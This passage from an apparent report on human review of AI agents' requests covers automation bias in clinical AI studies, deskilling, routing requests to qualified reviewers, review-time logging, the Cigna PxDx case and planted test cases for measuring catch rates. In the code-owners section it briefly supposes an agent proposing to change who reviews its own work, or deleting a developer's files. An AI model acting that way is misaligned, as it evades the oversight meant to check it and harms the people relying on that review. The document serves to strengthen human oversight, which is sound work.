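| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but was still wrong more than half the time. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers didn't compare these results with reading without AI. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to rate even without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors the suggestions caused.

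A smaller study, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, did include that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that 10 readers judged mammograms first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. In the cancer cases that the tool had failed to flag, the readers' median catch rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. On healthy women's images that the tool had wrongly marked, however, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

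Both changes would also appear if readers had become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, so the lack of a warning from the tool may not explain the whole drop in cancers caught. Eye tracking slightly supports the idea that readers searched less. On the cancers the tool missed, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 when reading alone. If the same holds for approval loops, experts will dismiss a mistaken warning more readily than they will notice a missing one.

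Experience therefore seems to help, but it falls well short of fully protecting experts. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues also replaced some of their correct answers with an AI system's wrong ones.

### Whether training in AI helps

Teaching reviewers how AI systems fail is an obvious way to close the second gap. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and put errors into three of the six recommendations for the other half.

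According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them. Participants could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

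That average includes the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the three faulty cases was about 28 points. Because everyone had access to advice, the trial compares bad advice with good advice and doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone.

The trial also doesn't show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it, and untrained physicians might have lost more. In LaPresse's *AI in medicina* (2026), the epidemiologist Massimo Ciccozzi and his colleague Francesco Branda say that physicians with over 10 years' experience were more vulnerable in this trial, and that AI training can even lower vigilance by making people feel competent. The first claim conflicts with Dratsch's results, and a comparison by years of experience would be imprecise with 22 physicians in each group. The trial can't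 support the second claim because it had no untrained group.

A follow-up trial tested warnings about particular cases instead. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark. For each case, they saw a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

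The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light is probably more useful, because a physician can't tell from a general figure which recommendation to doubt. But the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and the warnings could be less effective against mistakes that language models share, because other models may find it harder to spot an error they would have made too. An organisation that adopts this idea should record the agent's actual mistakes and test whether the warning system flags them.

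### When the AI system gets worse

Reviewers often learn how reliable a system is when they start using it, and the system may then change. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated this. They asked 48 people to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help, and told them the system had been 96% accurate in testing. The paper calls the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

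The researchers set the AI's recommendations to be right on 9 of the first 10 recordings, 6 of the next 10, 5 of the 10 after that, and none of the last 10. In the last group, they also paired each heart sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first group to 58% in the last. Following every recommendation in the last group would have given them a score of zero, so they did override many wrong ones. But only 6 of the 48 participants said afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said so.

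#### Answering before seeing the advice

Half the participants had to classify each recording alone before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to protect them, because they would have their own view to compare with the AI's. It didn't improve accuracy overall. On the last 10 recordings, these participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The difference of 12.5 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27, calculated from the published averages and spreads. This is weak evidence that answering first does harm, and the experiment doesn't support the idea that it helps.

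These participants' unaided accuracy did not decline significantly, so they had the skill to do better than they did. Yet their confidence in their unaided answers fell. The researchers suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the machine. Years of experience made no difference to the results.

Other research favours having reviewers answer before they see the AI's recommendation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which people deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation before forming a judgment, and physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw its explanation first. The order seems to have mattered little in a US trial with 70 physicians. Life.hu's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026) gives its average scores as 85% when the AI offered the first opinion, 82% when it offered the second,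 and 75% for physicians who used conventional sources. Answering first can reduce anchoring, but a reviewer who trusts the AI more than themselves may still change a correct answer.

The provisional answers are still worth recording because software can use them to detect a decline in the AI's accuracy that reviewers miss. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If each case has only two possible answers, the doctor and the AI disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. When the AI is right 90% of the time, they disagree in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of cases. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, they disagree in 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%. That increase would be a reason to investigate even if every doctor still trusted the AI. Harder cases could cause a similar increase, so somebody has to look at the cases before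 blaming the AI.

### Reviewers who stop doing the work themselves

A developer who used to write database changes, and now only approves those an agent writes, may gradually become worse at judging them. Researchers call this deskilling. The evidence for it comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI tools mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured deskilling directly. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study wasn't randomized, so differences between the patients, the season or some other trend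 might explain the fall, as the review points out.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

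| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point after adjustment, so the study found no clear sign that the doctors had lost skill or learned from the tool. The study compared each doctor with their own earlier results, which is an advantage over the Polish design, but it could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

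In both studies, doctors still performed the examination themselves with a tool's help. A reviewer who only approves gets less practice than those doctors, so deskilling could be worse in approval loops, though neither study tests this. ThePrint describes a 2026 study by Anthropic in which people who delegated software tasks entirely to AI worked faster but learned less of the skill. This suggests that new reviewers may never acquire the knowledge that today's reviewers brought from earlier jobs.

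Charlotte Blease, who researches AI in health care, argues in an article shared on the HIFA forum that some deskilling is inevitable and not necessarily bad. She says that if AI becomes consistently better at a technical task, making doctors continue to do it could harm patients. Her argument holds for skills that nobody needs any longer, but a reviewer who must catch the AI's mistakes still needs enough skill to recognise them, even if they no longer need to type commands quickly.

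An organisation can have reviewers regularly do some of the work without AI, such as making one database change a week from start to finish. It should also retest them now and then, because the colonoscopy results are too mixed to show how quickly skills fade.

### Qualification routing step by step

At a company whose agents propose changes to software, qualification routing could run as follows:

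1. Classify the request by what a reviewer must know to judge it. A new button and a new database structure are both code changes, but they belong in different classes.
2. Define the competence each class needs as something a person can do. "Can say which customer records this command will alter, and how to restore them" is a better definition than "senior engineer".
3. Test whether each reviewer can do it, using cases with known answers.
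4. Match the request to someone who has passed, has time for it and is independent of the requester.
5. Pass the request on if no such person is available, to a qualified reviewer elsewhere or into a queue that waits for one.
6. Log the class of the request, the reviewer, the date of the test they passed and any departure from the rule.

Fixed rules can do most of the classifying. For example, any command that touches the customer database goes into the database class, however the agent describes it. Some requests belong in two classes, such as a software release that changes both the payment code and the database, and each part needs its own qualified reviewer. The rules will also misclassify some requests, so reviewers need a button for handing back cases they aren't competent to judge, and managers shouldn't count its use against them.

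#### Testing people instead of trusting titles

A job title is weak evidence that a reviewer can judge a case, because the person may have been appointed for reasons unrelated to the requests they now review. A reviewer's self-assessment is no better as evidence. Life.hu describes a study of 111 junior medical students in which misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, and the students' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right.

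The test has to include cases where the AI is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues found that all three groups of radiologists scored between 79.7% and 82.3% when the AI's suggestions were right. Only the wrong suggestions separated the experienced radiologists from the rest, so a test without them would have passed all three groups or none. The test also needs good requests, because otherwise a candidate could pass by rejecting everything. The planted cases that measure reviewers' catch rates at work can be reused in this test.

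#### When nobody qualifies

Whoever runs the review process should decide beforehand what happens when no qualified reviewer is available, because otherwise it is tempting to send the request to anyone who is free. A routine database change can wait, but an urgent repair might need an outside specialist on call, or two people who each understand part of the problem and decide together. If the company lets an unqualified reviewer decide in an emergency, it should log the decision as an exception and have a qualified colleague check it afterwards. The number of exceptions in a month shows whether the company needs to train or hire somebody.

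### Existing rules on who may review

#### Code owners

Software teams already use a simple form of qualification routing. On GitHub, a service for storing code and managing changes to it, a project can include a file named CODEOWNERS that lists the people or teams responsible for each folder or type of file. When somebody proposes a change to files that have owners, GitHub automatically sends those owners a review request. The project can also require their approval before anyone merges the change into the protected version of the code.

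This covers the matching and, through GitHub's record of reviews, the logging, but it doesn't test competence. Whoever edits the owners file decides who owns what, and an owner may have left the team or never have read the code. If the file names several owners, one approval is enough, so the least knowledgeable member of a team can approve a change that the others would reject. A file's location is also only a rough guide to the knowledge a reviewer needs, because a change in one folder can break something in another. The owners file should have its own owner, or an agent could propose changing who reviews its work and anyone could approve that change.

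Code owners review a change before it becomes part of the shared code, but they don't see the commands an agent runs on a developer's computer. Routing changes to them wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the developer's files, so those commands need separate controls.

#### Insurance denials

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or alter care on grounds of medical necessity (whether the patient needs the treatment). Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law thus addresses two of the three gaps by specifying what the reviewer must know and what they must look at.

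A 2023 federal rule applies to Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their public health insurance. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with expertise in the field relevant to the service must review the decision. The reviewer doesn't always need the same specialty as the treating doctor, so a general cardiologist might review the refusal of an operation that only some heart surgeons perform.

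Both rules largely let the insurer choose the reviewer. The insurer decides who counts as competent and doesn't have to test them. The rules also apply only to refusals of care, so insurers can still let software approve treatments. This limit is reasonable, since wrongly refusing a treatment harms patients more directly than wrongly funding one. But a doctor with the right specialty could sign hundreds of refusals without opening the files and still meet the expertise requirement.

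### Sharing cases among experts

An organisation that knows who its best reviewer is may be tempted to send that person everything. A rule that a senior engineer must sign off every AI-assisted code change can similarly leave a few people with all the reviews if there are few senior engineers.

Suppose a company receives 150 requests a day. Fifty are database changes, of which 5 are bad, and 100 are ordinary code changes, of which 10 are bad. The company has three reviewers, one expert and two less specialised colleagues, and each can properly check 60 requests a day. The expert catches 90% of the bad requests of either kind. The colleagues catch 75% of the bad ordinary changes but only 30% of the bad database changes.

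If all 150 requests go to the expert, who checks 60 in order of arrival and approves the other 90 without properly checking them, the expert will on average check 6 of the 15 bad requests and catch 5.4 of them. If the company instead gives each reviewer the same mix of 50 requests, every request gets a proper check. If it assigns requests by competence, the expert takes the 50 database changes and the colleagues take 50 ordinary changes each.

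| Arrangement | Bad database changes caught, of 5 | Bad ordinary changes caught, of 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the expert | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Same mix for all three | 2.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Routing by competence | 4.5 | 7.5 | 12.0 |

Most of the gain comes from using three people's time instead of one's. Assigning the expert to the database changes adds another 1.5 catches without extra staff. The expert is better than the colleagues at reviewing both kinds of change, but the advantage is 60 points on database changes and only 15 on ordinary ones. The assignment therefore slightly lowers the catches among ordinary changes but raises them by more among database changes.

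If an expert rushed through all 150 requests at two minutes each instead of skipping most of them, they would have to catch 80% of the bad ones to match the 12 catches. That is unlikely for someone who needs five minutes per request to catch 90%.

#### Assigning cases by algorithm

With many reviewers and many kinds of request, software can do this calculation. In 2024, Alves and colleagues published DeCCaF (Deferral under Cost and Capacity Constraints Framework), a method for assigning fraud alerts to experts. A model learns from past decisions how likely each expert is to make each kind of error, given the features of the case. A second program then finds the assignment with the lowest total expected cost that keeps every expert within their capacity, using different costs for missed fraud and false alarms.

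The method doesn't need several experts to have judged the same case, so it is practical for organisations where one person decides each request. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other ways of assigning cases. The tests show that the calculation works when experts' errors follow patterns a model can learn, but real reviewers may be less predictable.

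Past decisions are useful for training only if somebody knows which were right, and in most approval loops nobody does. Bad requests may also be too rare to learn from. If 1% of the 500 requests a reviewer has decided were bad, the reviewer has seen only 5 bad ones, too few to estimate a catch rate even when all kinds of request are pooled. A small company will do better with a competence test and a hand-written table of who may review what.

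Routing by past performance also makes it hard for anyone new to qualify. If the expert reviews every database change, the two colleagues won't get better at reviewing them, and the company will have no substitute when the expert is ill. The company can have a colleague make a separate decision on a few database changes each week, with only the expert's decision counting. This gives the colleague practice, and comparing the two decisions shows the company when the colleague is ready to take the test.

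## Measuring review time

A qualified, independent reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a request without reading it. Measuring review time is the easiest way to look for such approvals, because the software can record it for every decision and nobody needs to know which requests were bad. But review time is only an upper limit on how long the reviewer spent looking at the request.

### What to record

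The log needs to show when the reviewer opened the request, which evidence they viewed and when, and when they decided. AWS recommends recording when the system notified the reviewer and when the reviewer responded. Those two times show how long the requester waited, but they can't distinguish a careful review from a careless one. Suppose the system notifies two clerks of similar invoices at 9:00, and both approve at 11:34. The first opened the invoice at 11:30 and the supplier's record at 11:31. The second opened the invoice ten seconds before approving it. Both took 154 minutes to respond, but the first clerk's review took 4 minutes and the second's took 10 seconds.

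A page can also be open while the reviewer isn't reading it. The first clerk may have answered the phone at 11:31 and talked for two minutes. A coding agent's prompt appears whether or not the developer is at the desk, so an approval after 20 minutes may follow a coffee break and a one-second glance. The software can stop the clock while the approval window is in the background, but it can't detect whether the reviewer is reading the window when it's in front.

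The time a page was open is the longest the reviewer could have spent reading it, so it can rule out a full reading if it is short, but it can't confirm one.

Even this maximum is wrong if the reviewer read the material somewhere else, such as in a meeting or in the email that announced the request. AWS suggests sending people who approve by email a temporary link to a document with the full background. The software should log when they open it. The log should also include checks made away from the screen. If the clerk phones the supplier, for example, it should include the number and the time of the call.

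Batch approvals can distort measured review times. If a reviewer selects 50 requests and approves them all with one click after 10 seconds, the reviewer has spent an average of 0.2 seconds on each. Software that records 10 seconds for every request will report a total of 500 seconds, 50 times the actual review time.

### Setting a lower limit

A lower limit on review time is the shortest time a competent person would need to do the check. For ordinary text, it can be estimated starting from reading speed. Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most reading between 175 and 300.

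At an average speed of 240 words a minute, a reviewer needs 2.5 minutes to read a 600-word request. In 10 seconds, the reviewer would read only 40 words, so someone who approves the request that quickly can't have read all of it. A fast reader, at 300 words a minute, would still need 2 minutes. The faster speed is the better basis for a limit, because the aim is to find approvals where a full reading was practically impossible, and a limit based on the average would also flag people who read quickly.

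Word counts are a poor guide to how long it takes to review commands and tables of figures, since a three-word command can delete a database. For these, the organisation can time several competent people doing unhurried checks and take the fastest correct check as the minimum. It can also use any step in the review that has a known minimum time. If phoning a supplier takes a few minutes, a clerk who approves the supplier's new bank account after 40 seconds hasn't made the call.

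The limit should apply only to approvals. A reviewer can reject a request as soon as they find one serious fault, which may be in the first line, but to approve it they have to check everything that could be wrong.

Some approvals below the limit are sound. A developer who read the command for running the tests at 10:00 doesn't need to study it again at 10:05. A clerk who held an invoice because a document was missing only has to check that document when the invoice comes back. Software can recognise these repeats by comparing each request with those the same reviewer has already approved, and apply a shorter limit. It has to compare what the action will do as well as its wording, because the command `python3 setup.py` stays the same even if the agent has rewritten `setup.py`. Few requests should qualify for the shorter limit, since reviewers are most likely to stop reading when requests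 repeat.

### Three signals to compute

The simplest signal is the share of approvals with review times below the limit, calculated separately for each kind of request. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether review time fails to rise as the agent's work becomes more complex, and whether it drops while the approval rate stays constant. Either could mean that the reviewer's attention is fading. Their position paper doesn't test how well these two signals identify bad approvals.

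The following invented figures show the first two signals for two reviewers. The limits assume 300 words a minute.

| Length of request | Share of requests | Lower limit | Reviewer C, median time | Reviewer D, median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 80% | 20 seconds | 45 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 300 words | 15% | 60 seconds | 105 seconds | 42 seconds |
| 600 words | 5% | 120 seconds | 190 seconds | 41 seconds |

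Most requests are short, so the two reviewers would have similar medians overall. But D spends about 40 seconds on every request, so at least half of D's decisions on the longer ones fall below the limit. Those longer requests may well be the ones that most need a careful check. Length is only a rough measure of complexity. For a coding agent, the number of files a command changes may work better.

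The third signal is harder to interpret. Suppose C's median for 300-word requests falls from 105 seconds in January to 45 in June, while the approval rate stays at about 97%. C may have stopped reading, or may have learned where the problems usually are. The steady approval rate is weak evidence either way, because even a careful reviewer approves nearly everything when few requests are bad.

Review times that fall while the approval rate holds steady could raise a false alarm. In the breast-screening data from England, readers sped up by a quarter over 200 cases, while the share of women they did not recall, which corresponds to the approval rate, barely moved. This pattern would probably have triggered an alarm, although cancer detection had not measurably changed.

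A record of the evidence reviewers viewed can help show whether they became faster through practice or neglect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. If C opened the supplier's record for 90% of new bank accounts in January and 20% in June, practice is a poor explanation for faster reviews, because even an expert can't verify an account without looking it up.

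### Radiologists at double speed

Experimental evidence suggests that reviewing faster causes errors. In a pilot study, Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) asked five radiologists to report on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each read 12 scans at their normal speed and 12 at about twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 readings at normal speed (10%) and 16 of 60 at double speed (27%), and four of the five radiologists did worse at the faster speed.

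With only 120 readings, the size of the effect is uncertain. Treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 30 percentage points for the increase. The researchers also told the radiologists to speed up, which resembles working to a deadline. By contrast, most people in a log of review times chose their own speed, and some are fast because they are skilled or the case is easy. The mammogram readers sped up by choice, and by much less than double, without a measurable loss.

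The two findings can both be true if reviewers have some time to spare and errors rise only when they have too little time for the necessary steps. If so, an auditor should compare a reviewer's time with the time the check requires, because comparing it with a colleague's time would mainly show who works quickly.

### When longer decisions aren't better

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether people use AI advice better when more depends on their decisions. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease from 40 images of computer-generated creatures. They first worked alone, then judged the same images with an AI system's recommendations, 12 of which were wrong.

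Johnson randomly assigned participants to low or raised stakes. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and that their £1.50 bonus would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The raised-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and that their £4.50 bonus would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

With AI advice, the group with raised stakes took longer over each diagnosis than the other group. They were no more accurate overall, and they gave the wrong answer more often when the AI was wrong. A manager who saw only the review times would have thought they were more careful.

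Johnson also looked at decisions where a participant had been right alone and the AI then gave wrong advice. Under low stakes, the odds of keeping the right answer roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time (odds ratio 3.09). Longer decisions were also associated with rejecting correct advice, so people who took their time tended to trust themselves whether or not they were right. Under raised stakes, the odds ratio for keeping the right answer was about 1 (3.09 × 0.32), so participants were no more likely to resist wrong advice when they took longer.

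These estimates are imprecise, and Johnson didn't control how long people took. Being unsure might have made someone both hesitate longer and follow the AI. Johnson suggests that participants found it hard to confirm their own judgments, which would explain why extra time helped so little. A clerk can use five more minutes to phone the supplier, but if the invoice is all they have, they may spend the time worrying and then accept the label "matched to purchase order".

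### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had signed more than 300,000 refusals of payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Each signature let a refusal go ahead, so it counts as an approval in this report.

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of conditions for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary, and marked mismatches for refusal. According to former employees, doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds.

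Cost helps explain the speed. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014, the company considered adding a nerve test to the list, expecting to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A full review would have cost more than that, so the refusals would have saved money only if doctors spent almost no time on them.

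#### The company's reply

Cigna (2023) responded in a July press release that the media had misrepresented the process. In a longer list of facts, Cigna says PxDx only matches codes, without algorithms or AI, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says the check happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from receiving care. Cigna also says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that a doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code.

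Most of this doesn't address the review time. The 94% are claims the software paid automatically, while the 1.2 seconds applies to refusals that doctors signed. Cigna says its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

#### What the average can prove

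If the average of 1.2 seconds per refusal is right, careful reading was impossible in nearly all cases. At most 2% of the refusals could have taken a minute or more, because 2% at 60 seconds each would alone bring the average to 1.2 seconds. At least 98% took less than a minute, which is hardly enough time to open a patient's file and read it.

The average review time doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong. Some doctors might have signed the same refusal after an hour with the file. ProPublica describes a patient, himself a physician, who appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Because the second Cigna doctor reached the same decision as the first, lack of time may not have been the only problem.

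A higher average would prove much less. Suppose a reviewer decides 100 requests in an average of 4 minutes each. They could have approved 90 of them after 10 seconds each and left the other 10 open for 38.5 minutes each while doing something else. The median of 10 seconds would show this, and so would the share of approvals below the limit.

#### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in 2023. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, they accuse the company of falsely claiming that a medical director decides whether care is medically necessary. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the patients misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that Judge Dale Drozd let the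 proposed class action proceed in March 2025 but ruled that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing on some counts. According to Courthouse News, Cigna had said it didn't use PxDx to evaluate those three plaintiffs' claims.

At that stage, a judge decides only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible legal claim. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court at the end of October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people. That request concerns who may sue together, not whether Cigna's reviews were lawful.

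### How reviewers can game the measure

Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, according to ProPublica. Cigna says the directors have no incentive to refuse claims. But if signing is the quickest way to clear a case, scoring directors on speed encourages them to sign.

If a manager punishes short review times, reviewers can fake longer ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of reviewers' behaviour are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once it becomes a target. A reviewer who knows that approvals under two minutes cause trouble can open a request, read the news for two minutes and approve it. Doing this for 120 requests takes 240 of the day's 300 reviewing minutes and catches nothing. Opening ten requests in separate tabs is faster because the clock runs on all of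 them at once. Reviewers can also click on every attachment to create a record of having viewed the evidence.

Some ways of getting around a minimum review time show up in the recorded times. If the minimum is 120 seconds and many approvals come between 120 and 130, the reviewer is probably waiting for the time to pass. If the review times for one morning add up to eleven hours, the reviewer had several requests open at once. But reviewers can learn to avoid these patterns too, and each new countermeasure requires closer monitoring.

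Leaving review times out of pay, targets and rankings is more effective, because reviewers then have little reason to fake them. The organisation should still tell reviewers that it records the times and explain why. A secret limit would be harder to game, but reviewers would probably discover it the first time somebody questioned a fast approval, and they would then have reason to distrust the whole system.

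### The cost to privacy

Mitchell and colleagues describe this kind of monitoring as workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. A detailed log of review times shows when reviewers took breaks, how their pace changed during an illness, and whether they read more slowly than their colleagues. A reviewer with dyslexia may take longer, and one who listens to a screen reader at high speed may finish in less than a minimum time based on ordinary reading speed.

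An organisation can calculate the three signals using only the times at which a reviewer opened a request, viewed evidence and decided. It doesn't need to record keystrokes, webcam images or eye movements, which would be much more intrusive. Managers can usually work with totals for each kind of request, such as "30% of approvals of new bank accounts fall below the limit". Individual records can stay with an auditor who opens them only to answer a specific question, and the organisation can delete them after a fixed period. In the European Union, such records are personal data, so the employer needs a stated purpose for collecting them and can't keep them indefinitely.

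Reviewers on small teams are harder to protect. If only one person approves database changes, the total for those changes is that person's individual record.

### From a short time to an inquiry

Suppose the log contains 60 approvals below the limit in a month. The auditor finds that 35 were for repeats of requests the reviewer had already read, 10 were for changes the team had discussed in a meeting, and 5 had wrong times because of a software fault. The reviewer probably didn't read the other 10, but these may all have been harmless requests that a careful reviewer would also have approved. A manager who issued a warning for every short time would have been wrong at least 50 times.

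Before anyone draws a conclusion, the auditor should check the log and then ask the reviewer what happened. If some approvals remain unexplained, a qualified peer can review those requests again without seeing the first decision. The auditor should also check how many requests arrived that day and whether a deadline was close. If every reviewer falls below the minimum review time on Friday afternoons, the schedule is a more likely cause than carelessness.

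Sanctions may also fall on the wrong person. By ProPublica's account, Cigna designed a process in which doctors signed refusals in bulk and were scored on speed. Disciplining one doctor for a 1.2-second review would have left that process in place for the next doctor. Reviewers who expect punishment also have reason to hide how little time they had, and if they do, the organisation loses its best source on why the approvals were so fast. A manager can still discipline a reviewer for deliberate deception, such as logging a phone call that never took place, once the auditor has established the facts.

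## Testing reviewers with planted cases

A reviewer who spends four minutes on every request may still approve bad ones. You can't calculate the reviewer's catch rate from a log of review times, because any mistaken approvals look the same in it as correct ones.

An auditor could look for wrongly approved requests by having a peer recheck the approvals, but this is slow when bad requests are rare. In the invented example of 1,000 requests, Reviewer A approved 972, of which 2 were bad. If a qualified peer rechecks 100 of the 972 at random, there is about an 80% chance that the sample contains neither bad one. At four minutes per request, the recheck takes nearly seven hours, and finding no bad approvals would show only that they aren't common.

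With planted cases, the organisation writes the bad requests itself, so it doesn't have to search for real ones. Where one request in 100 is bad, finding 50 real bad requests would take about 5,000 requests. If a reviewer rejects 40 of 50 planted bad requests, the catch rate on those cases is 80%. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers was a one-off test of this kind, but an organisation can plant cases continuously during normal work.

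### How to run the test

The easiest way to write a realistic case is to take a sound request and break one rule that reviewers are supposed to check. For an invoice, the writer can change the bank account or raise the amount above the purchase order. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a similar method for training doctors to review research. The researchers put ten errors into each of five published papers by breaking the guidelines for reporting studies.

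The cases should vary in difficulty. An invoice for ten times the ordered amount tests whether the clerk is looking at the screen. A new bank account with no confirmation call tests whether the clerk follows the procedure. An invoice paid three months ago and resubmitted under a different number tests whether the clerk searches the records. Before using a case, the organisation should have two qualified peers judge it without time pressure, and drop it if they disagree. Like the competence test for reviewers, the set needs some good requests, preferably ones that look odd.

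Approving a planted case must have no real effect, as in Anthropic's study. A payment system can give each planted case a hidden number and discard the case after the decision. A separate check can then block any payment with that number before it reaches the bank. A planted case can also cause trouble when a reviewer handles it well. A careful clerk may phone a real supplier about a forged letter, so the case should use an invented supplier, or somebody should be available to explain that it is a test.

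The software should insert planted cases at random times, because reviewers who expect one every Monday will be careful on Mondays. Random timing also lets the organisation compare catch rates early and late in the day. The organisation has to settle the scoring rules beforehand. If a clerk puts a planted invoice on hold and asks for a missing document, that should normally count as a catch, since no money has left the account.

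The software should reveal that the request was a test and show the fault as soon as the reviewer has decided. If it waited until the end of the week, a clerk who caught a planted fraud would spend days investigating it.

### How many cases are enough

Chance affects a score based on few cases. If the true catch rate is *p* and the reviewer sees *n* planted bad requests, the score will fall within this margin of *p* about 95% of the time:

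margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a reviewer's true catch rate is 80% and the test has 50 planted cases, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The reviewer could easily score anywhere from 69% to 91%.

The formula wrongly gives a margin of zero for a perfect score. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of bad requests, the chance of catching all *n* planted cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which is the 95% upper limit on the miss rate. A reviewer who catches all 50 planted cases could still be missing 6% of bad requests.

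| Planted bad requests | Margin at a true catch rate of 80% | Upper limit on the miss rate if none is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±25 points | 30% |
| 50 | ±11 points | 6% |
| 100 | ±8 points | 3% |
| 400 | ±4 points | 0.75% |

The shortcut is slightly too high for small numbers. For 10 cases, the exact limit is 26%.

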